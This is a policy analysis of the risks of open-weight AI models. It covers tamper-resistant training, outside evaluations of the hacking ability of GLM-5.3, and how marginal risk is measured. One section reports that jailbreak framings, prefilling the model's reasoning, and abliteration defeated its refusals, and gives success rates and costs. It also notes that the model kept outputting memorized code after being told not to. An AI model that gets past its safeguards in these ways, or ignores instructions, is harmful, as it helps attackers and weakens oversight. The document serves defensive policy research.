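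The experiment used small models that were not competitive with others of their size, so the results may not carry over to leading models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence on this. It found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, became more effective as models grew, and withstood adversarial fine-tuning.

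Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can prevent a model from learning a whole field of science or engineering, but does little about narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They also regard OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss as ineffective, which suggests that results depend on how the filtering is done. It is unclear how useful filtering would be against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and removing it would also make the model worse at finding and fixing flaws.

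Using a newer method, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting such text. Bringing a model with 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The extra computing would still be affordable for a model this small. But needing 20 times as much text could be an obstacle on a subject where little has been published, which is more likely to be true of weapons than of medicine.

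### How other defences have held up

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, according to *TamperBench* (2026). Most of the defences in Casper and colleagues' survey are applied after a model's main training. A defence's inventors often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other teams attack them. The more durable defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tamper Attack Resistance, for example, held up best in Che and colleagues' experiment but left a model that could barely write a coherent answer.

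This difference between inventors' and outsiders' results is a reason for caution about *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER*, because the researchers who built each defence also chose the attacks on it. Filtering's advantage over the older methods is large enough that outside tests would probably confirm some of it, but they might not confirm the figure of 10,000 steps.

Casper and colleagues hold that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make this harder. They are not sure that current defences make it hard enough to matter, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

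### Credit for a low ceiling

A rule can still reward developers who make that modification harder. The invented model scores 48 as released and 57 after a competent outside team has fine-tuned it. Suppose a second developer filters its training data and publishes a model that also scores 48, but the same team can raise its score only to 50. A test of the models as released gives both developers the same result, so the second gets no credit for filtering its data. It might even do worse than a rival that trained its model to refuse more of the test questions, although removing refusals is much easier than teaching a model knowledge it lacks.

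A rule based on the modified score gives developers a reason to choose defences that survive modification. After modification, the first model scores 57 and the second 50, both below the threshold of 60. If the regulator lowered the threshold for modified open-weight models to 54, the second developer could publish its weights and the first could not.

A fixed safety margin can't do this. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", under which protective measures begin at a capability level below the one considered dangerous, and Tse and colleagues want more conservative triggers for open weights. A buffer helps when nobody has measured the effect of modification. But that effect ranged from 1 to 47 points across the Llama versions in the table above, and the safety gap grew with model size. A buffer based on small models would be too narrow for large ones, and a buffer wide enough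 for a model with hidden knowledge would be needlessly strict for a model without it.

The regulator could instead ask what it costs to push the model over the threshold. With C(b,t) as the best score anyone could get with budget b at time t, that cost is:

R(t) = the smallest b for which C(b,t) ≥ 60

The model passes if R stays above the assumed downloader's budget throughout the period the rule covers. If one team gets the model to 60 for $200,000, R is at most $200,000. A failed attempt at $1 million doesn't prove that R is above $1 million, so a developer should get only limited credit for its own failed attempt, and more credit after several independent teams have also failed.

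Those teams would need to give the model a search tool and relevant documents, since a filtered model can still use information that was removed from its training data if someone supplies it. They would also need to check that the model is still useful, or a developer could get credit for a model that resists tampering only because it is broken. TamperBench already measures harmful behaviour and general ability after an attack, and applies the same set of attacks to different models, which would make developers' results easier to compare.

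The credit should apply only to the danger tested. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) shows how specific such a test may have to be. Evo 2 is a model trained on genetic sequences, and its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The researchers fine-tune the model on such viruses, then test separately whether it can model their sequences, predict the effects of mutations and predict virulence. A developer could show that the model stays weak at one of these tasks after fine-tuning without showing the same for the others, and none of these results would give a regulator evidence about the model's ability to hack.

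## What outside testers and users found after release

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose and modified the models themselves. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.3, which anyone could modify. Within nine weeks, four outside groups had reported on its hacking ability, other people had posted altered copies, and commentators were arguing about whether it had led to any serious attacks.

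### Two weeks with partners, then the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two more weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, including Tsinghua University and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

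Z.ai said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Such counts depend heavily on checking. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a project in which manual review of 759 program crashes confirmed only 9 previously unknown flaws. ChinaTechNews describes Z.ai's 2,436 vulnerabilities as verified, which would make them much stronger evidence than a count of crashes. The partners used the model Z.ai gave them, and these reports mention no retraining.

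The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as KIberblick reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026). Unsloth's compressed copy, *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, was online the same day. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes even with compression, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle.

The delay gave defenders a short head start on fixing flaws. It did much less to strengthen the safeguards, which Anthropic bypassed with little trouble a month later.

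### One benchmark, with scores from 4% to 61%

Many of the figures people quote for GLM-5.3 come from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model writes attack code and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the code and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves. Full marks require arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can make the program run any code they like.

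Z.ai reported a score of 54.4%, or about 8.7 points per task. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Blanco's summary in *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built a complete exploit, meaning working attack code, in 50 of 410 attempts (12%).

The two figures differ mainly because Z.ai's includes partial credit. A model could average 50% by earning 8 points on every task without completing a single attack, or by completing half the tasks and scoring zero on the rest.

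The Japan AI Safety Institute's results, published on 30 October, support this explanation because they include both kinds of figure. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes these results and the score from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published its assessment on 17 September.

| Tester | What the tester counted | Result for GLM-5.3 |
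|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute, first settings | Average points, one try per task | 3.8% |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | Average points, one try per task | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | Average points | 54.4% |
| CAISI | Average points, best of three tries per task | About 61% |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | Tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution | 17% (7 of 41) |
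| Anthropic | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 12% (50 of 410) |

The Japanese institute's single run with corrected settings scored 52.1% by points and 17% by complete attacks, or seven complete attacks in 41 attempts. Anthropic's success rate would produce about five in the same number of attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. CAISI's higher score is also to be expected, because taking the best of three tries raises the average without any change to the model.

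The published accounts of these tests don't mention any training to increase a model's abilities. The Japanese institute appears to have used the model as released. Blanco doesn't specify whether Anthropic's 50 exploits came from the original model or a copy with its refusals removed.

### How the Japanese institute nearly missed the result

The 3.8% in the table came from a fault in the test. With the institute's first settings, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 had averaged 2.80. The institute found in its records that GLM-5.3 had not called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack code it had written for those tasks earned no points.

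The institute then changed three settings in the software that passed tasks and results to the model. Two ensured that the model received its own earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, almost 14 times the first result. GLM-5.2's rose only from 2.80 to 3.37. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which mattered most.

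The same repair raised one model's score by a fifth and the other's by far more, so a regulator couldn't correct for poor testing by adding a fixed percentage to every score. The repair involved no retraining, data about hacking or unusual skill, so a downloader might have set the model up properly from the start.

The institute caught the error because a new model had scored lower than the old one. If the first score had been 3 points instead of 0.61, it would have looked like a modest improvement, and the testers might have published it. If a rule had required strict safeguards for any model that averaged 50% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would have easily avoided them with the first settings but needed them with the second. So a rule based on demonstrated capability depends on the tester's competence, even when nobody has altered the model.

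The corrected results also have limits. The institute ran V8 on its own, without the sandbox that isolates it in a real browser, so a full score doesn't mean the model could take over someone's computer. All the flaws were already public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them, or even finished attack code, during training.

### What Anthropic found beyond the benchmark

An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a local build of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's developer. This is one success by a professional, and there is no count of failed sessions to compare it with, but it is more direct evidence of dangerous ability than a high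 score on tests that use old flaws.

Anthropic also used an internal test of 100 tasks drawn from open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) says that Anthropic interprets this as a threshold crossed. The numbers are small for that conclusion. If each model made one attempt per task, a model with a true success rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 100. The evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 is stronger on ExploitBench, where several testers agree.

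On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built 56 exploits in 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 built 50, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to trusted defenders because of what it could do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and finding that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without adequate safeguards supports Anthropic's own policy. Its figure for GLM-5.3 is still credible because it fits the results from Japan and from Z.ai. The comparison between the two models would be harder for outsiders to check because few of them can use Mythos Preview.

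### Refusals removed for a few thousand dollars

Fasano and colleagues also measured how easily an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Presenting the request as part of an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's private reasoning for it, which anyone running their own copy can easily do, worked 92% of the time. A copy with its refusals removed complied every time.

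None of these methods worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison reflects how people access the models as well as how developers trained them, since Claude's customers can't edit its weights. The simulation measured whether the model would help with an attack. It didn't run any code, so an attack the model helped with might still have failed.

The team used abliteration to remove the refusals. The method is based on 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and that editing out that part made the model much more compliant. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, abliteration cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from more than 90% to about 3%, with almost no loss of ability. Anthropic's first attempt took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400. Vonk gives a lower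 price of about $1,200, and a small criminal group could afford either amount.

Abliteration adds no hacking skill, so we learn little from it about how much the model could improve with further training. It may not even raise the model's score on a hacking test, as the next results suggest.

### Three completed attacks and a memory problem

The security research firm Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3 in 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In those three, it moved from a compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular called this the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

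GLM-5.2 refuses more than 90% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench but refused none of Irregular's, probably because JailbreakBench's requests are openly harmful, while a technical task inside a simulated network can look like ordinary security work. CAISI had already found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. For this kind of hacking, then, refusals may hide very little of what the model can do when it is tested as released. Such a test can still miss what the model could do with better tools, more attempts or further training.

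Irregular's other finding suggests that some scores are too high. In a separate test, the firm planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs it provided an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The model repeatedly output memorized code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

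A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, which wouldn't work on a flaw that had always been there. A high score on a test with planted flaws may therefore overstate how well the model would find new flaws. Memorizing known flaws is still useful to an attacker whose target hasn't fixed them. Blanco reports that one exploit for a publicly listed flaw cost Anthropic $20.40. In the Japanese test, all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each attack that achieved arbitrary code execution.

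### What Z.ai's further training added

No outside group is known to have trained GLM-5.3 for greater hacking ability and published the scores. The closest evidence comes from Z.ai's own work on the previous model, GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which dates GLM-5.2 to June 2026, found it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and noze quotes Z.ai as saying that every gain came from post-training, the stage that follows a model's long initial training. Axios reports that part of this training let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

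| Z.ai's own results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai had an interest in reporting a large gain, but the Japanese institute found a gain of almost the same size. With the corrected settings, the average ExploitBench score rose from 21.0% for GLM-5.2 to 52.1% for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, up from none for GLM-5.2.

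GLM-5.2 was already public, and two months later a strong team could get far more from it than its score of 24.4% suggested. The CyberFactory team also made gains by training on real software flaws, whereas OpenAI failed to improve gpt-oss much at hacking. The gains in the table are much larger for building attacks than for finding flaws, so a regulator who looked only at CyberGym would have seen a small improvement.

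Most people who download the model couldn't repeat this work. Z.ai had its own training software, data and practice environments, and it knew how it had built the model. It may also have started from an unpublished version of the base model instead of the finished GLM-5.2. The comparison is therefore evidence of what a very well-resourced developer can do, but only weak evidence of what a team with $1 million could do. But Z.ai published the result, so people with far less money can now start from GLM-5.3.

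The Japanese institute's own conclusions changed just as quickly. On 2 October it reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced ability to write attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 five weeks earlier. By the end of the month the institute had tested GLM-5.3 and found that it outscored Claude Opus 4.8, the hosted model used for comparison. In the new report, the institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't mean the model lacks it.

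Combining models can increase what an attacker can do without any further training. Noah Lebovic's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (2026) compares two open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker than Z.ai's earlier GLM 5.1 when each worked alone, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two could do more together. If one model solves six scenarios and a weaker one solves four, including two that the first could not, an attacker with both can solve eight, a gain that testing the weaker model alone would not reveal.

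### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after Z.ai published the weights, too late to affect the decision to release them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and US government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation that included ExploitBench, on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

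That left four days in which a worrying result could have changed Moonshot's plans. It was also only a week after launch, and the Japanese institute's trouble with its settings suggests that a week is little time for careful elicitation. The testers presumably used the model as Moonshot was then offering it. To find out what a downloader could do by fine-tuning Kimi K3, they would have needed Moonshot to give them the weights early or run the training for them.

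### Altered copies in circulation

According to Blanco's summary of Anthropic's report, developers posted abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

Some people who posted copies of GLM-5.3 advertised them for use in attacks. In early October, Hugging Face took down a copy whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted its conditions, and claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different group described its copy as built for offensive cybersecurity and said the copy had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what someone types.

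These descriptions are advertising, and they mostly concern what a copy will agree to do, not how skilled it is. Criminals wrote ransomware and keyloggers long before AI could help, so a copy that produces them on request isn't necessarily more skilled than the original GLM-5.3. A copy trained on real software flaws would be more worrying, but its label might look much the same. To tell the two kinds of copy apart, someone would have to run both and the original on the same hacking test.

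Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that anyone designed it for those purposes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Security researchers have legitimate reasons to want a model that won't refuse. But a standard based on what a downloader can get has to count copies with their safeguards removed, whatever their makers intended.

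### Lambert's argument from the lack of attacks

Some evidence suggests that attackers use open-weight models. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which intruders installed one on hijacked cloud computers, which also let them avoid the cost of hardware. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites work by the security company CrowdStrike and by Google on attackers who use AI to write malicious software and one-off scripts. These cases show that attackers find AI useful, but they don't connect GLM-5.3 with a serious attack.

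Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, based an argument on that absence on 6 October. According to Blanco, Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people associated with Mythos, but more than a month after the weights became public, there was little public evidence that anything had changed. Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden jump. In Blanco's reading, this weakens the case for banning open models.

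Lambert also acknowledged having much to learn about cybersecurity and said the true answer would take years. Only 39 days had passed since the release, and by Zhang's median figure, an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days before any investigation begins.

Attribution is the bigger difficulty. Investigators may recover the malicious code without learning which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. The same problem affects Lambert's observation that public information links most AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Companies can search their records of hosted models for abuse, but nobody keeps such records for private copies of GLM-5.3. Suppose attackers used hosted and open models 100 times each, and investigators identified the model in 20% of the hosted-model attacks and 2% of the open-model attacks. The public record would show 20 attacks with hosted models and two with open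 ones.

The quiet first weeks that Lambert cites are good evidence against an immediate disaster but weak evidence about anything smaller. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that GLM-5.3 would or wouldn't cause a moderate rise in attacks. If a publicly attributed case by 6 October had a 20% chance of appearing with such a rise and a 2% chance without one, the lack of a case should lower their estimate from 50% to about 45%. For a wave of attacks so large that it had a 90% chance of producing a case, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 9%.

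They also concern harm more than ability. Years with little damage would be a reason to raise the capability threshold for hacking, but not to test models less thoroughly.

By the end of October Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed, though Lambert cautioned that the incident was a poor indicator of new harm because the industry has a long history of hacks. Lambert's best guess was that the surge came from more people and resources going into finding and fixing flaws.

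That is plausible, since Z.ai's partners alone had reported more than 2,000 flaws before release, and defenders using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000. Disclosure makes a flaw public and usually means that someone is trying to fix it. But attackers also learn where to look, and defenders have less time to install the fix when a model can turn a known flaw into working attack code for about $20. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how many organisations had not yet installed the fixes when attackers broke in through those flaws, and which models the attackers used.

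## Marginal risk: comparing a release with what is already available

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, any developer with an equally capable model could question whether releasing it would do any harm. The second model might be well over a capability threshold, but attackers could already download GLM-5.3, so keeping the second model private would seem to protect nobody. The strength of this argument depends on the second release's marginal risk, which is the risk it would add.

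### The 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the test that later work on marginal risk usually cites. They thought that warnings about open models often left out the comparison. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for example, but so can the internet. For each kind of misuse, they recommend six steps:

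1. Describe the threat, including the likely attackers, their resources and their method.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examines one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing emails to biological weapons, and judges six of the seven analyses incomplete. Those six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk of misuse, though the paper does not call them wrong.

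They also worked through two cases themselves. Open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for it and defenders could use the new ones too. They added more risk for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no special skill produce them on a laptop, and anyone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Older tools existed in both cases, but the cases differed in how much easier the new tools made the job and how well anyone could defend against misuse.

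Kapoor and colleagues reached their verdict on software flaws in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Both assumptions are harder to make after GLM-5.3, so that verdict is now less reliable, though the test itself may still be sound. They also warned that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh added risk against added benefit and covers only known dangers.

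NTIA also assessed marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the US government to collect evidence, compare it with a threshold for each risk, and consider intervening if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

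NTIA's most useful addition was asking the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best before the open-weight model is released, because nobody can recall it afterward. The first release to reach a dangerous level of ability therefore matters far more than later ones.

Evidence on marginal risk is still limited. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

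### A high score can add little, and a low one a lot

A capability standard is a test of whether a model reaches a set threshold, while marginal risk is the change that releasing the model would make. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60. A competent team can score 66 with model A, but it can already score 65 with the best public model, so releasing A adds only one point even though A is above the threshold. In another field, model B is below the threshold, but releasing it would add 17 points because the same team can score 57 with it and only 40 with the best public alternative.

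Which release does more harm depends on how harm rises with capability. If expected harm doubles with every five points, and a given score means the same amount of harm in both fields, model A raises harm by about 15% and model B raises it more than tenfold. But model A starts from a much higher level of harm, so model B adds only about twice as much in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

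A regulator therefore needs both the threshold and the comparison. The threshold shows that model A is dangerous, and the comparison shows that withholding it would achieve little while its rival stays public. A regulator who used only the threshold would allow the release of model B, which would do more harm than the release of model A.

Assessing marginal risk also doesn't remove the need for worst-case fine-tuning. Marginal risk is the difference between the new model's score and the score of what is already available, so the estimate is no more reliable than those two scores.

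### Both models need the same elicitation

Suppose a new model scores 50 as released and 64 after fine-tuning, while a public rival scores 52 as released and 60 after fine-tuning. The result of the comparison depends on which scores the tester uses.

| What the tester compares | New model | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Both after fine-tuning | 64 | 60 | +4 |
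| Only the new model fine-tuned | 64 | 52 | +12 |
| Only the rival fine-tuned | 50 | 60 | −10 |

People who download either model can fine-tune it, so the fair comparison is between the fine-tuned versions, where the new model leads the rival by 4 points. The as-released comparison suggests that the new model adds nothing, because it trails by 2 points before fine-tuning. The lead changes because fine-tuning adds 14 points to the new model's score and only 8 to the rival's. Gains differ like this in practice, for example when one developer has filtered its training data and another has only trained its model to refuse.

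Fine-tuning only the new model triples its apparent contribution, from 4 points to 12. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst-case capabilities of rival open-weight models because they did not fine-tune those models for harm or give them the same tools. They lacked the capacity to repeat the training on every model, but they did test Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a partial substitute for a rival with a browser.

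This error overstates the risk that the new model adds, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little. If a rival beats the new model even when only the new model has had extra training, the rival is more capable. Testers can therefore start by fine-tuning only the new model, and they need to fine-tune the rival only if the new model comes out ahead.

gpt-oss did come out ahead on one test. On most of OpenAI's biology tests some other open-weight model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss, but on TroubleshootingBench, whose laboratory procedures are not online, both the original and the fine-tuned version clearly beat the open-weight rivals. Unequal fine-tuning can't explain the original's lead. OpenAI's own summary, that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, is fairer than saying it added none.

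An unequal comparison can do more harm when someone reuses its figures. Suppose the developer of the next model uses the published score of 64 as its baseline but tests its own model only as released. The model scores 58, so the developer reports a difference of −6. If fine-tuning would have raised that score to 70, the true difference is +6. A published baseline is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports how much effort went into obtaining it.

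Even in an equal comparison, the difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If each score has an independent margin of error of 4 points, the difference has a margin of about 5.7, so the true gain could easily be zero when the measured gain is 4. A developer that reports "no significant difference" after a small test may not have tested enough. It would be better to report the upper end of the range for the true gain, which here is almost 10 points.

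### Which baseline is fair

Testers also have to decide what to compare a model with. In the table below, a hypothetical open-weight model scores 60 after fine-tuning. The most capable closed model would score 70 without its safeguards, but someone trying to misuse it gets only 45 because the provider blocks many requests and closes accounts.

| Baseline | Score available | What the new model adds |
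|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, fine-tuned | 57 | 3 |
| Closed model without its safeguards | 70 | −10 |
| Closed model as a misuser can actually use it | 45 | 15 |
| Search engines and other non-AI tools | 30 | 30 |

The fair baseline for measuring what the release changes today is the best tool a misuser can already use. Here that is the open-weight model, which scores 57, so the release adds 3 points. The closed model, which scores 70, would be the right baseline only for people who can get past its safeguards.

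The strength of those safeguards has to be tested. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since users had got around their protections. The refusal-free version of o3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests is a reasonable stand-in for what a skilled attacker could use, but it is too high a baseline for an opportunist and so understates the risk that an open release adds. By 2026 a refusal-free baseline was also less realistic for some models, such as Claude, which resisted the methods that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

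The non-AI baseline instead measures how much risk AI as a whole has added. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this. Researchers build a scenario such as a cyberattack, estimate each step without language models using historical rates, case studies and expert advice, and then estimate the same steps with a model available. The result doesn't shrink when another company publishes a model, so it is better for tracking the total added risk.

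*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports the same inconsistency and adds that some developers compare their models with human performance. Two companies could therefore both report a "low marginal risk" while using quite different baselines.

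Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new language model with others may help estimate the risk that one release adds. But they reject any policy that would allow an open-weight release because it is only slightly riskier than the previous one, calling this a slippery slope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A baseline fixed in the past is clear and consistent, but it could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline reflects current conditions but may allow "risk creep".

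Developers could report both numbers. In the example, they would say that the release adds 3 points to what is public and that public models now stand 30 points above non-AI tools. A regulator could use the first number to judge whether withholding this model would help, and the second to judge whether the overall situation is still tolerable.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups estimated in 2026 how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute in July, gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking ability. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

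AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second simulated whole networks. One network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

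*Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from December 2025 in overall ability and from February 2026 in hacking.

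| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests, so the table can't show whether the lag grew between July and October. AISI's figures are the best evidence of a trend because one team measured both periods, and they suggest the lag shrank. The estimates broadly agree on a lag of three to seven months, which is more informative than any change within that range.

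These figures probably overstate the lag for a determined downloader. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. It also can't say whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On one exploit-building benchmark, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within about five months, although the lag is six or seven months on Epoch AI's broader index.

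If the best open-weight model is always a few months behind the best closed models, it will always score below a baseline set by closed models without their safeguards. Every open release will then seem to add no risk, even if both kinds of model become extremely dangerous.

Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier, which creates a similar problem. Models above the frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models level with it standard tests, and models well below it simplified checks and self-governance by industry. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A developer could use the second judgement to justify light checks on the model that most increased the capabilities people could download.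 Distance from the best open-weight model would be a better guide to that increase.

Open-weight models lag the best closed models by a few months. That gives defenders with access to the closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar ability without safeguards.

### Four small steps over a threshold

Suppose the best public model scores 50 after fine-tuning, the threshold is 60, and a regulator approves any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best model already available. Four developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last.

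| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added since the start | Against 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 | Below |
| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 | Below |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 | Below |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 | Above |

The regulator approves all four releases, and public models are now over the threshold. No developer broke the rule, and each added only 3 points. If harm doubles with every five points, harm is now more than five times its starting level. Each release also adds more harm than the one before, even though the capability gains are equal. If the starting level of harm is 1, the first release adds about 0.5 and the fourth about 1.8.

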